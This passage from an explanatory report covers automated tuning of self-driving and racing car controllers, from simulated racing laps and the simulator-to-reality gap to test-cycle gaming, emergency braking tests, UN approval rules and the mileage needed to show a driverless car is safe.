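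One genetic algorithm adjusted the boundaries of terms such as "far to the left", and another adjusted the steering position that each rule specified. The two algorithms alternated for 100 rounds. The researchers evolved six controllers, each with 8 to 35 rules, and all of them steered correctly in the two added cases.

Onieva and colleagues tested the controllers on the route the drivers had used, at 15 km/h in curves and 25 km/h on straights. Most followed the straights well, but all drifted off the line after curves. They suggest that the speed may have been too high, or that the controllers kept the wheel turned after a curve because they could not look ahead.

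The controller's inputs support the second explanation. A person sees the end of a bend coming and starts to straighten the wheel, but this controller receives only the current distance and angle, so no set of rules would let it do the same. The fitness function could not reveal the problem because it compared each steering response with the recordings separately. It never simulated a drive, in which an error at one moment would affect the next.

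The controllers drifted even on the route their data came from, so the trial gives little reason to expect them to steer well on other roads. The trial also did not test the extreme positions that the researchers had added by hand.

### TunerCar's simulated and physical laps

TunerCar, the CMA-ES toolchain for small racing cars, relied on a simulator calibrated against the physical car. O'Kelly and colleagues weighed the car and balanced it on the edge of a ruler to find its centre of mass. They measured its moment of inertia (its resistance to turning) by hanging it from two parallel wires and timing how it twisted. This gave 0.047 kg·m², about 15% more than the value from a computer drawing. In 19 speed tests, the car drove about 0.5 m/s slower than commanded.

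At least one measurement seems to be wrong. The centre of mass is reported to be 0.147 m from both the front and rear wheel centres, which adds up to 0.294 m, but the wheelbase is 0.317 m. The position of the centre of mass affects whether the front or rear tyres lose grip first, so an error of 2 cm could matter in a car this small.

The toolchain also includes an online planner to compensate for errors in the simulator. As the car drives, the planner generates short paths from its current position to several points ahead, discards those that hit an obstacle and gives the controller a path to follow. A car that has slid off the planned line can therefore rejoin it smoothly. However, the planner uses a model of the car's dynamics, so if that model overestimates grip, the new path may be too demanding as well.

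O'Kelly and colleagues compared TunerCar with hand-tuned cars on three tracks where they had held races. The percentages in this table are calculated from their lap times.

| Track | TunerCar | Fastest hand-tuned car | Reduction in lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torino | 17.96 s | 18.29 s | 1.8% |
| Porto | 8.11 s | 9.10 s | 10.9% |
| Philadelphia | 16.19 s | 17.00 s | 4.8% |

These experiments ran "primarily in simulation", whereas the hand-tuned times came from past races. The advantage, which is less than 5% on two of the tracks, may therefore come partly from the simulator. The search could also change the car's physical properties.

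The 2019 report claims improvements of 6% to 12%, which does not match the table. The range may combine two comparisons, because elsewhere the report gives an advantage of 6% over random search and "up to 12%" over expert solutions. The 12% figure fits Porto if the time saved is divided by TunerCar's own lap time instead of its rival's.

The 2020 conference paper by O'Kelly and colleagues claims an improvement of 7% to 21%. Its abstract does not explain the increase, but the comparisons must have changed, because the advantage over random search grew from 2 s to more than 15 s a lap and the advantage over experts grew from 0.81 s to more than 2 s. A saving of 15 s could be 21% of a lap only if the slower lap took at least 71 s, so the percentages probably describe the comparison with experts, unless the tracks were much longer.

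O'Kelly and colleagues ran the physical tests in a loop of narrow corridors with right-angled turns. For these tests, they let the search change only the car's total mass and the front-to-back position of its centre of mass. They then altered the real car to match the winning design and ran it with the optimised path and speeds. They graph the best solutions' performance in simulation and on the car but do not state the difference in the text, so neither range of percentages measures how much faster the physical car became.

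### Correcting the plan from tracking errors

TunerCar finishes its search before the physical car drives, whereas Wachter, Willert and colleagues at TU Wien used the car's own laps to correct the plan in *Spatially-Aware Adaptive Trajectory Optimization with Controller-Guided Feedback for Autonomous Racing* (2026). They represented the racing line as a NURBS curve, a spline whose control points have adjustable weights. They used CMA-ES to search for the control points, their weights and the spacing along the curve, minimising lap time plus penalties for leaving the track or turning too sharply.

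Each candidate sets the path and the relative speed at every point. The program then scales all the speeds by the same factor until the car is just within its speed and acceleration limits everywhere. The most demanding point therefore determines the lap time. If the acceleration limit at that point halves, the lap takes √2, or about 1.4, times as long, unless the search finds a gentler path or slows the car there.

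These limits come from a map that divides the track into cells. Each cell holds a factor M that multiplies a nominal acceleration limit. After the car has driven, the program compares its actual path with the plan. A car that brakes too late may not leave its line until further on, so the program traces each error back to the last switch between braking and accelerating. It then updates the cells along that stretch:

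K = V / (V + R)

new M = old M + K · e

Here V is the uncertainty about the cell, R is the measurement noise and e is the weighted tracking error. The limit rises when the tracking error is small and falls when it is large. If V and R are equal, K is one half, and an e of −0.2 lowers M from 1 to 0.9, which reduces the permitted cornering speed by about 5%. Wherever the car follows its line closely, each new plan uses more acceleration until the tracking error reaches the chosen threshold.

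In simulation, the comparison was with the group's own plan using fixed limits.

| Simulated track | Fixed limits | Adapted limits | Reduction in lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1Aut | 20.02 s | 16.54 s | 17.38% |
| Operngasse | 7.49 s | 6.24 s | 16.69% |
| Wall1 | 16.82 s | 15.71 s | 6.60% |
| Levine | 11.08 s | 10.42 s | 5.96% |

The 17.38% in the paper's abstract is the best of four results. For the hardware test, the team drove a one-tenth-scale car round a circular track, using three sets of tyres. Before adaptation, the car followed a deliberately cautious plan and completed a lap in 7.53 s.

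| Tyres | Lap after adaptation | Reduction from 7.53 s |
|---|---|---|
| Four slick tyres (high grip) | 5.29 s | 29.7% |
| Slick front, off-road rear (medium grip) | 5.56 s | 26.2% |
| Four off-road tyres (low grip) | 5.73 s | 23.9% |

None of these reductions is close to the 7.60% that Wachter and colleagues report for hardware. But the high-grip lap is about 7.7% shorter than the low-grip one, which matches 7.60% within rounding. The published figure therefore probably measures the difference between tyres rather than the benefit of adaptation, so comparing it with the 17.38% does not show that more than half the gain disappeared on the real car.

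The reductions of 24% to 30% are not comparable with the simulated ones either, because their baseline was a cautious plan. A fair comparison would use a fixed plan that engineers had tuned carefully for each set of tyres.

The map would be blank on an unfamiliar track. The physical car needed about ten laps to adapt, and a simulated car needed eight on F1Aut. Wachter and colleagues did not test whether anything learned on one track helped on another. Their method depends on driving the same course repeatedly, and they contrast racing circuits with public roads, where conditions change unpredictably.

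The first lap is the most dangerous. In another simulation, the researchers added two patches with 80% less friction. The program corrected the plan for the first patch only after the car had driven onto it and left its line. The same thing happened at the second patch on the next lap. By the usual cornering formula, such a patch cuts the safe speed by more than half. Wachter and colleagues also warn that setting the acceleration limits to their maximum or average values can make the car unstable and cause a crash, so the limits should start low everywhere on an unfamiliar track.

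### A full-size racing car

Betz and colleagues (2022), in *TUM autonomous motorsport*, describe a much faster trial. Their team from the Technical University of Munich entered the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a race for full-size driverless cars. They tuned their motion planner's cost weights on a computing cluster, using a gradient-free search algorithm that adjusts its population size to cope with noisy scores. Fitness was the average lap time, with a penalty for exceeding the acceleration limits. When a car crashed or left the track, the program could score it by how far it had travelled.

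Betz and colleagues report that the search gave good results after a few hundred iterations, but they do not give lap times before and after tuning. The team then used a hardware-in-the-loop simulator, which runs the driving software on a computer like the car's own and connects it to a simulated car and sensors. This can reveal timing problems that an ordinary simulation misses. The team confirmed settings on the track only after this stage.

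The simulator's tyre data came from warm tyres. The tyres work best at 80 to 100°C, but they reached only 50°C on the track at Indianapolis. The team could no longer rely on the simulator to estimate how fast the car could corner, so they raised its speed in small steps. Steering delays also kept the car from changing direction as quickly as its trajectory required. A new racing line with more gradual changes in curvature reduced the required rates of change by 38%.

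During one of these speed increases, the car entered a turn at 61 m/s (220 km/h) and spun through 360°, stopping just before the edge of the track. Two faults together caused the spin. New turbocharger settings, introduced that morning, made the engine power surge and fade. Then the car briefly lost its GPS position, and when the signal returned, the sudden correction made the controller steer more sharply. The software could not recover from a slide.

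The team won the race with an average lap of 66.2 s in the final run. At a later event in Las Vegas, the car spun while another car was overtaking it. The software had treated the other car's old position as a second vehicle, and the car swerved to avoid it. The software also allowed more cornering force than the tyres could provide, because its acceleration limits were set for a left turn on banked track and the car was swerving right on a straight. Betz and colleagues write that they had known about all the contributing weaknesses but accepted them as trade-offs.

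Each spin came from a combination of faults rather than from a badly tuned setting alone. A search that scored the planner with perfect sensors and a steady engine would have missed both combinations, however many laps it simulated.

### Noise, varied physics and transferability

Better measurements can reduce errors in a simulator but not eliminate them. Engineers can also make the search less likely to depend on the errors that remain.

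A search can favour robust candidates by adding noise to the starting position, sensor readings or control commands, then scoring each candidate over several runs. TunerCar's simulator always returned the same lap time for the same settings, so a candidate could win with a line that one small disturbance would ruin. Zheng and colleagues' best pure-pursuit car was similarly fragile and often failed to finish after small changes to its settings. Scoring each candidate under disturbances would have lowered the rank of many fragile ones. But too much noise can make the task too hard to learn, as it did in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment.

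Another remedy is to vary the physics between runs by changing the tyre grip, the car's mass or the steering delay. In the earlier bend with a 30 m radius, a search with the friction coefficient fixed at 0.9 will favour a speed close to 16.3 m/s. If the coefficient varies from 0.6 to 0.9 and any candidate that slides is rejected, the speed falls to 13.3 m/s. A quarter-circle of the bend then takes about 3.5 s instead of 2.9 s, even on a dry road. The slower car would still slide on a wet road with a coefficient of 0.5, where the limit is 12.1 m/s. Someone has to choose the range, and the Munich team's experience shows how easy it is to overlook a condition such as cold tyres.

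In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) made the search account for where the simulator is unreliable, instead of varying the simulator. Their transferability function uses a description of a candidate's behaviour to estimate how well the simulator predicts what that candidate will do on the physical robot. The estimate is based on data from a few physical trials. The search can then treat transferability as a second objective alongside the simulated score.

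In an invented example for a car, engineers describe each candidate by its highest sideways acceleration and carry out three test drives.

| Highest sideways acceleration | Largest distance between simulated and real paths |
|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 0.1 m |
| 5 m/s² | 0.2 m |
| 7 m/s² | 1.1 m |

A function fitted to these results would predict poor transfer at 7 m/s². If the simulator's fastest candidate corners at 8 m/s², the search can then favour a slightly slower one that corners at 5 m/s². However, three drives cannot reveal every simulator error. If the simulator also ignores a steering delay, two candidates with the same highest acceleration could transfer very differently, but the function would give both the same prediction.

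The search also needs a separate score for good driving, because high transferability does not make a controller safe. A controller that drives the car into the same wall in simulation and in reality transfers perfectly.

The TunerCar, Munich and TU Wien trials do not compare the same search with and without added noise, varied physics or a transferability objective, so they do not measure how much any of these remedies would help a physical car.

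### Searching on the car itself

Running the whole search on the car would avoid the reality gap but take far too many laps. At 66 s a lap, the 9,600 runs that Zheng and colleagues allowed each optimiser would take more than seven days of non-stop driving, not counting tyre changes, repairs or crashes. Even 300 laps would take five and a half hours. Most searches on hardware therefore start from a simulated solution or use a method that needs few trials, such as Bayesian optimisation.

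A car can also run the search in the background while a simpler controller drives. Zhu, Elliott and colleagues (2020), in *Learned and Controlled Autonomous Robotic Exploration in an Extreme, Unknown Environment*, designed a genetic algorithm of this kind for vehicles such as planetary rovers. One population evolves estimates of the ground's friction, which the program scores by how well they predict the vehicle's recent movements. A second population evolves steering and speed gains, which the program scores by simulating the next part of the route with the best friction estimates.

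Meanwhile, a pure pursuit controller drives the vehicle, and the evolved controller takes over only when its prediction and tracking errors fall below set thresholds. The fitness function also penalises large gains, which could make the vehicle unstable. In simulation, a 1 kg vehicle on a slippery 30° slope followed its path about as accurately as it did with a neural-network controller.

Zhu and colleagues tested this only in simulation, at a target speed of 0.2 m/s. The new controller is approved using data from the old controller's driving. In a faster car, if the new controller corners harder, the tyres may behave in ways those data do not include. Engineers could reduce this risk by initially limiting how much the new controller may differ from the old one, and by returning control to the old one if errors grow.

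Any such safeguard has to allow for the car's response time. In the Munich car, turning a laser-scanner reading into a control command took about 0.31 s on average, and the actuators added about 0.06 s. At the 74 m/s the car reached in Las Vegas, it travelled about 27 m during this combined delay. A limit on distance from the planned line must therefore leave room for the car to drift further before the correction takes effect.

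Raising the speed in small steps is another safeguard, but it works only if other conditions stay the same. The Munich team's car spun on a day when the engine settings had also changed. Menn and colleagues kept their test vehicle on the track with safe Bayesian optimisation, but that method also protects the car only while its assumptions hold.

### From closed tracks to public roads

Some of the physics carries over from small cars to large ones. If tyre grip is the same, a car ten times as long can take a bend with ten times the radius at about 3.2 (√10) times the speed. TunerCar's top speed of 9.5 m/s in Philadelphia corresponds to about 30 m/s (108 km/h) for a full-size car on a proportionally larger track. Small cars are therefore useful for testing whether a search produces lines that a controller can follow close to the limits of grip.

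Other properties do not scale in this way. Events happen about 3.2 times faster on the small car, so a steering delay of 0.06 s affects it as much as a delay of 0.19 s would affect the large one. Tyre temperature and suspension movement differ too. Failures are also far less serious on a model car, so a controller that hits a wall once in 20 laps may be acceptable. TunerCar's 3.5 kg car has about 160 J of kinetic energy at its top speed, while a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h has about 900 times as much.

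Closed tracks lack most of the situations that make public roads difficult. The Citroën followed a known route, and TU Wien's car drove repeatedly round a circle. In Las Vegas, each car faced a single opponent. The car being overtaken had to stay on the inside of the track and keep its speed within 5% of a target. None of these trials included pedestrians, junctions or drivers who behave unexpectedly.

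The trials were also too short to establish a low failure rate. Even if ten clean laps counted as independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure would still be about 26% per lap. However, even a single failed run can be informative. The Citroën's drift showed that its controller needed information about the road ahead, and the Munich car's cold tyres showed that its simulator modelled grip incorrectly.

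## What deployed vehicles and official tests show

Deployed cars drive much further than any trial car, but their makers publish little about how they choose the cars' settings. Official tests are easier to study because their procedures are public, so outsiders can compare a car's test results with its behaviour elsewhere.

### What companies have disclosed

The most detailed account from Waymo, the robotaxi company, concerns perception rather than steering. *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) describes how Waymo and the AI laboratory DeepMind used population-based training, which evolves the settings used to train a neural network.

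Many networks train at once, each with its own training settings. One of these is the learning rate, which controls how strongly a network adjusts after an error. Every 15 minutes, the program compares the networks, replaces the weaker ones with copies of stronger ones, and slightly mutates the copies' settings. Each copy keeps what its parent has learned, as in *Lamarck's Driving School*.

The network in the first experiments drew boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The engineers wanted it to find more than 99% of the pedestrians in a scene while raising fewer false alarms. The evolved version raised 24% fewer false alarms than a hand-tuned one. A network trained with the evolved settings also outperformed Waymo's previous network, with half the training time and computing. Chen adds that Waymo later applied the method to many other models but does not name them, so it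 is unclear whether any of them planned or controlled the car's movements.

To guard against overfitting, Waymo trained the networks on one set of examples, compared them on a second, and checked final performance on a third. The second set served as the tuning set, with up to 96 rounds of selection a day. Chen does not say whether the 24% was measured on the second set or the third. If it was measured on the second, part of it may be selection bias.

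The frequent comparisons also favoured networks that improved quickly over those that would have been better in the end. To counter this, the engineers divided the population into groups, had networks compete only within their own group, and tried giving unusual networks an advantage.

A 99% detection target can also allow a loss of safety. Suppose one network finds 995 of 1,000 pedestrians and raises 100 false alarms, while another finds 991 and raises 76. A search for the fewest false alarms that requires only 99% detection would choose the second, although it misses nine pedestrians instead of five. Chen reports that the evolved network kept a high detection rate, but gives no figure. The car might still detect a pedestrian this network missed, because Waymo also uses other networks and methods to detect people.

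In 2020, engineers at Baidu described using Bayesian optimisation in simulation to tune the feedback controllers of Apollo, the company's driving platform. Neither company's account compares the crash rates of cars with and without automated tuning.

### Why crash reports do not settle the matter

No publicly documented crash appears to have been traced to a controller tuned by evolutionary search. This is weak evidence of safety, because crash reports seldom describe how engineers chose the car's settings.

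Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, has asked for crash reports to state whether the car was outside its intended operating conditions, whether a relevant system failed and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants companies to report the miles driven. More detailed reports might still not reveal tuning by search, because a company could supply all this information without mentioning it.

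Even full disclosure would leave the cause uncertain. If a car following 5 m behind another hits it under hard braking, an evolutionary search may have chosen the gap, but an engineer who tested only gentle braking could have chosen the same gap. Investigators would need the tuning set, the fitness function and the rejected candidates to simulate the crash with other settings. They would also need to know how many search-tuned cars there are and how far they drive to tell whether these cars crash more often.

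### Fuel consumption on a published speed trace

Fuel-consumption tests show what can happen when carmakers know the whole test in advance. For decades, Europe used the New European Driving Cycle, in which a driver followed a fixed, published speed trace for just under 20 minutes with the car on rollers in a laboratory. The cycle included long stops and very little motorway driving, so an engine that switched off at standstill saved more fuel in the test than on a motorway commute.

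The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official carbon dioxide figures, which are proportional to fuel use, with records of fuel used on the road. It estimated that new European cars emitted about 8% more than their official values in 2001 and about 39% more in 2017.

A widening gap is better evidence that carmakers were adapting to the test than a constant gap, which could just mean that the test was gentler than ordinary driving, because the test's speed trace did not change. Some of the increase may still have other causes, such as wider use of air conditioning, which the test left out.

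Choosing the best official result can widen the gap without anyone cheating. The figures in this example are invented.

| Engine settings | Official test | Road | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 l/100 km | 6.5 l/100 km | 30% |
| B | 5.3 l/100 km | 6.2 l/100 km | 17% |

A carmaker that selects by the official test will choose A, although B uses less fuel on the road. This is legal if the car runs the same way in the test as on the road. Carmakers could also lower the test result by preparing the car as favourably as the rules allowed.

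In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using an illegal defeat device, software that made the cars' emission controls work less well on the road than in the test. The software recognised an emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. Outside the test, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. This case concerned air pollution, so it does not explain the gap in fuel consumption.

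A search could produce a similar device without anyone intending it. Suppose the fitness function rewards low emissions on the rollers and high power on the road, and the controller receives the steering angle. The wheel stays straight on the rollers, so a candidate that cleans the exhaust only when the wheel is straight would score well on both. Engineers could prevent this particular exploit by withholding the steering angle or by measuring emissions on the road.

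Europe began replacing the old cycle with a longer and faster one in 2017, but its trace is also published. The same research organisation estimated that the gap for new cars in Germany grew from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. These figures don't show that carmakers used evolutionary search, since engineers can also tune a car to a known trace by hand.

### Emergency braking beyond the test speeds

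Automatic emergency braking has also been tested at a few fixed speeds. *Braking Bad* (2022), from the American motoring organisation AAA, gives the required test speeds as 12 and 25 mph, though "required" overstates the status of tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurers' body that tested braking from 25 mph. The federal government had run only a few preliminary tests, at 20 mph, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Test Show Limits of Automatic Emergency Braking*.

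AAA tested four cars at higher speeds and in two kinds of junction crash. The results in the last three rows come from MotorBiscuit's *AAA tests reveal limitations of automatic emergency braking technology*.

| Situation | Test car's speed | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | 30 mph | 17 of 20 runs |
| Stationary car ahead | 40 mph | at most 8 of 20 runs |
| Car crossing at a right angle | 30 mph | none |
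| Left turn in front of an oncoming car | 10 mph | none |

At 40 mph, two of the cars hit the target in all five of their runs and each of the others hit it at least once, so the cars avoided a collision in at most eight runs. In the junction tests, none of the cars braked or warned the driver before impact.

The drop between 30 and 40 mph could occur even if engineers did not tune the cars to the official speeds. Suppose a system always starts braking one second before it would hit the target, at 8 m/s². It can stop from any speed up to 16 m/s (36 mph), so it would pass at 25 and 30 mph. At 40 mph, it would still hit the target at about 13 mph. A designer might choose to brake this late to avoid false alarms when the driver could still steer round the obstacle.

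A sudden failure just above an official test speed would be more suspicious. Braking distance rises by only 17% between 25 and 27 mph, so a car that always stops at 25 mph and never brakes at 27 mph probably has a limit set close to the test speed. AAA did not test the cars in small speed steps around 25 mph, and a sudden failure there would still not show whether a person or a search had set the limit.

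The junction failures are a clearer example of missing coverage. According to AAA, the two types of junction crash accounted for 39.2% of deaths in crashes between two passenger vehicles from 2016 to 2020, excluding crashes in which the striking vehicle had lost grip or left the road. A system that monitors only the area directly ahead may pass every rear-end test but be unable to detect a crossing car. If two cars approach a junction at right angles, at the same speed and from the same distance, each stays at 45° to the other's direction of travel until they collide.

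### Approval of driverless cars

Regulators cannot list every situation a driverless car will meet, so a new international framework combines tests with an examination of how the developer produced its evidence. Gardner (2026) explains in *UN Automated Driving Regulation* that the car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and that the manufacturer must support this claim with simulations, track tests and real-world driving.

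The manufacturer presents its argument and evidence in a document called a safety case. It must also operate a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the car's life. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of a draft of the framework, this system is subject to periodic internal and external audits. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report safety problems.

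The framework relies more on these procedures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting reports published with the *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations. European Union law already takes a similar approach. It supplements its tests for automated driving by requiring manufacturers to show in their own documentation that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios.

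The assessor can also run confirmatory tests, and delegates spent part of 2026 writing guidance on choosing them. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) would allow tests inside the system's intended operating conditions, at their boundary or beyond them. *Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026), from the engineering society SAE, proposes that the assessor could identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them.

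Such a request can expose a gap in the tuning set, but the scenario stops being held out once the manufacturer uses it to improve the car. Under a proposal in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer whose car appears to fail would repeat the test. If the car failed again, the manufacturer would develop a remedy and give the assessor evidence of it.

In the earlier braking example, a manufacturer whose car failed against a lead car braking at 8 m/s² could increase the gap to just over 20 m and pass a repeat of that test. If worn tyres then limited the following car's braking to 7 m/s², it would need a gap of 23.6 m and would still crash. An assessor checking the remedy therefore has to vary the test as well as repeat it.

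Audits could reveal problems that a handful of tests would miss. For an evolved controller, an auditor could ask how many candidates the search tried, which scenarios influenced the choice, and whether the tuning team had seen the final set of scenarios. An audit's value depends on who carries it out. Consumer Reports warns that, without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants objective criteria for deciding whether a car matches a competent and careful driver.

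### Legal status in late 2026

Governments voted for the framework on 24 June 2026, adopting the same requirements under two international agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998. Its legal effect differs between countries because only the 1958 agreement provides for members to recognise one another's approvals. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement.

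Draft UN Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, was not yet in force in October 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gave governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that this was expected to take about a month.

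The version under the 1998 agreement does not change American law by itself. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country must start its own process for adopting all or part of the rules, and can give notice if it finds that it cannot. For now, US manufacturers mostly certify their own cars, and NHTSA intervenes if it finds a defect or a breach of the standards.

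### How many miles are enough?

Monitoring cars in service is important because test driving alone would take too long to establish a low death rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND concluded that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

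Their best-known figure is 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the human rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting the limit from the rule of three, 3/N, equal to this rate gives

N = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12 and a half years to cover 275 million miles. If automated cars were as safe as human drivers, they would have only a 5% chance of meeting the requirement to drive that far without a death. To have an even chance, they would need a death rate about three-quarters lower. If one death occurred, the same method would require about 435 million miles in total.

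Kalra and Paddock thought the fleets of 2016 would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles to demonstrate their safety. Fleets are now much larger. The International Energy Agency estimates, according to CTV News, that China and the United States together had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025. If each drove 40,000 miles a year, they would cover 320 million miles a year, but those miles would be split among several companies' software.

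The human death rate includes deaths on fast rural roads, while many robotaxis drive mainly in cities. A company therefore needs to compare its cars with human drivers on similar roads, or it may credit its software with safety that comes from slower traffic.

### What a software update does to the evidence

The 275 million miles are evidence about one system only if that system stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a system reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the calculation assumes no change in the car or how people use it. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) likewise warns that periodic certification cannot keep up with changes in behaviour caused by software updates.

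Suppose one company's fleet drives 320 million miles a year and receives new software every month. Each version then drives about 27 million miles. Even if nobody dies that month, the 95% upper limit on that version's rate is about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

Combining the death rates of all versions can hide a dangerous one. If eleven monthly versions have half the human death rate and the twelfth has five times the human rate, the average for the year is still about 12% below the human rate. There would also be a 23% chance of no deaths during the dangerous version's month.

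Miles driven before an update are still useful evidence if engineers can show that the update leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged. For example, a new map symbol on the passenger's screen should not affect braking. This is harder to show after a search has retuned the controller, because several settings may have changed together. In an extreme case, Zheng and colleagues' racing car often failed after tiny changes to its settings.

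Engineers can replay earlier incidents in simulation with the new version, but this test depends on the simulator and covers only known incidents. They can also install the update on part of the fleet first and compare those cars with the rest in the same cities. They can detect a change in minor crashes sooner than a change in deaths. If the old version has one minor crash per million miles, it should have about 27 in 27 million miles, and a version with twice the rate would have about 54. That difference would be easy to detect, but a version could have fewer minor crashes and still be more likely to cause a rare fatal one.
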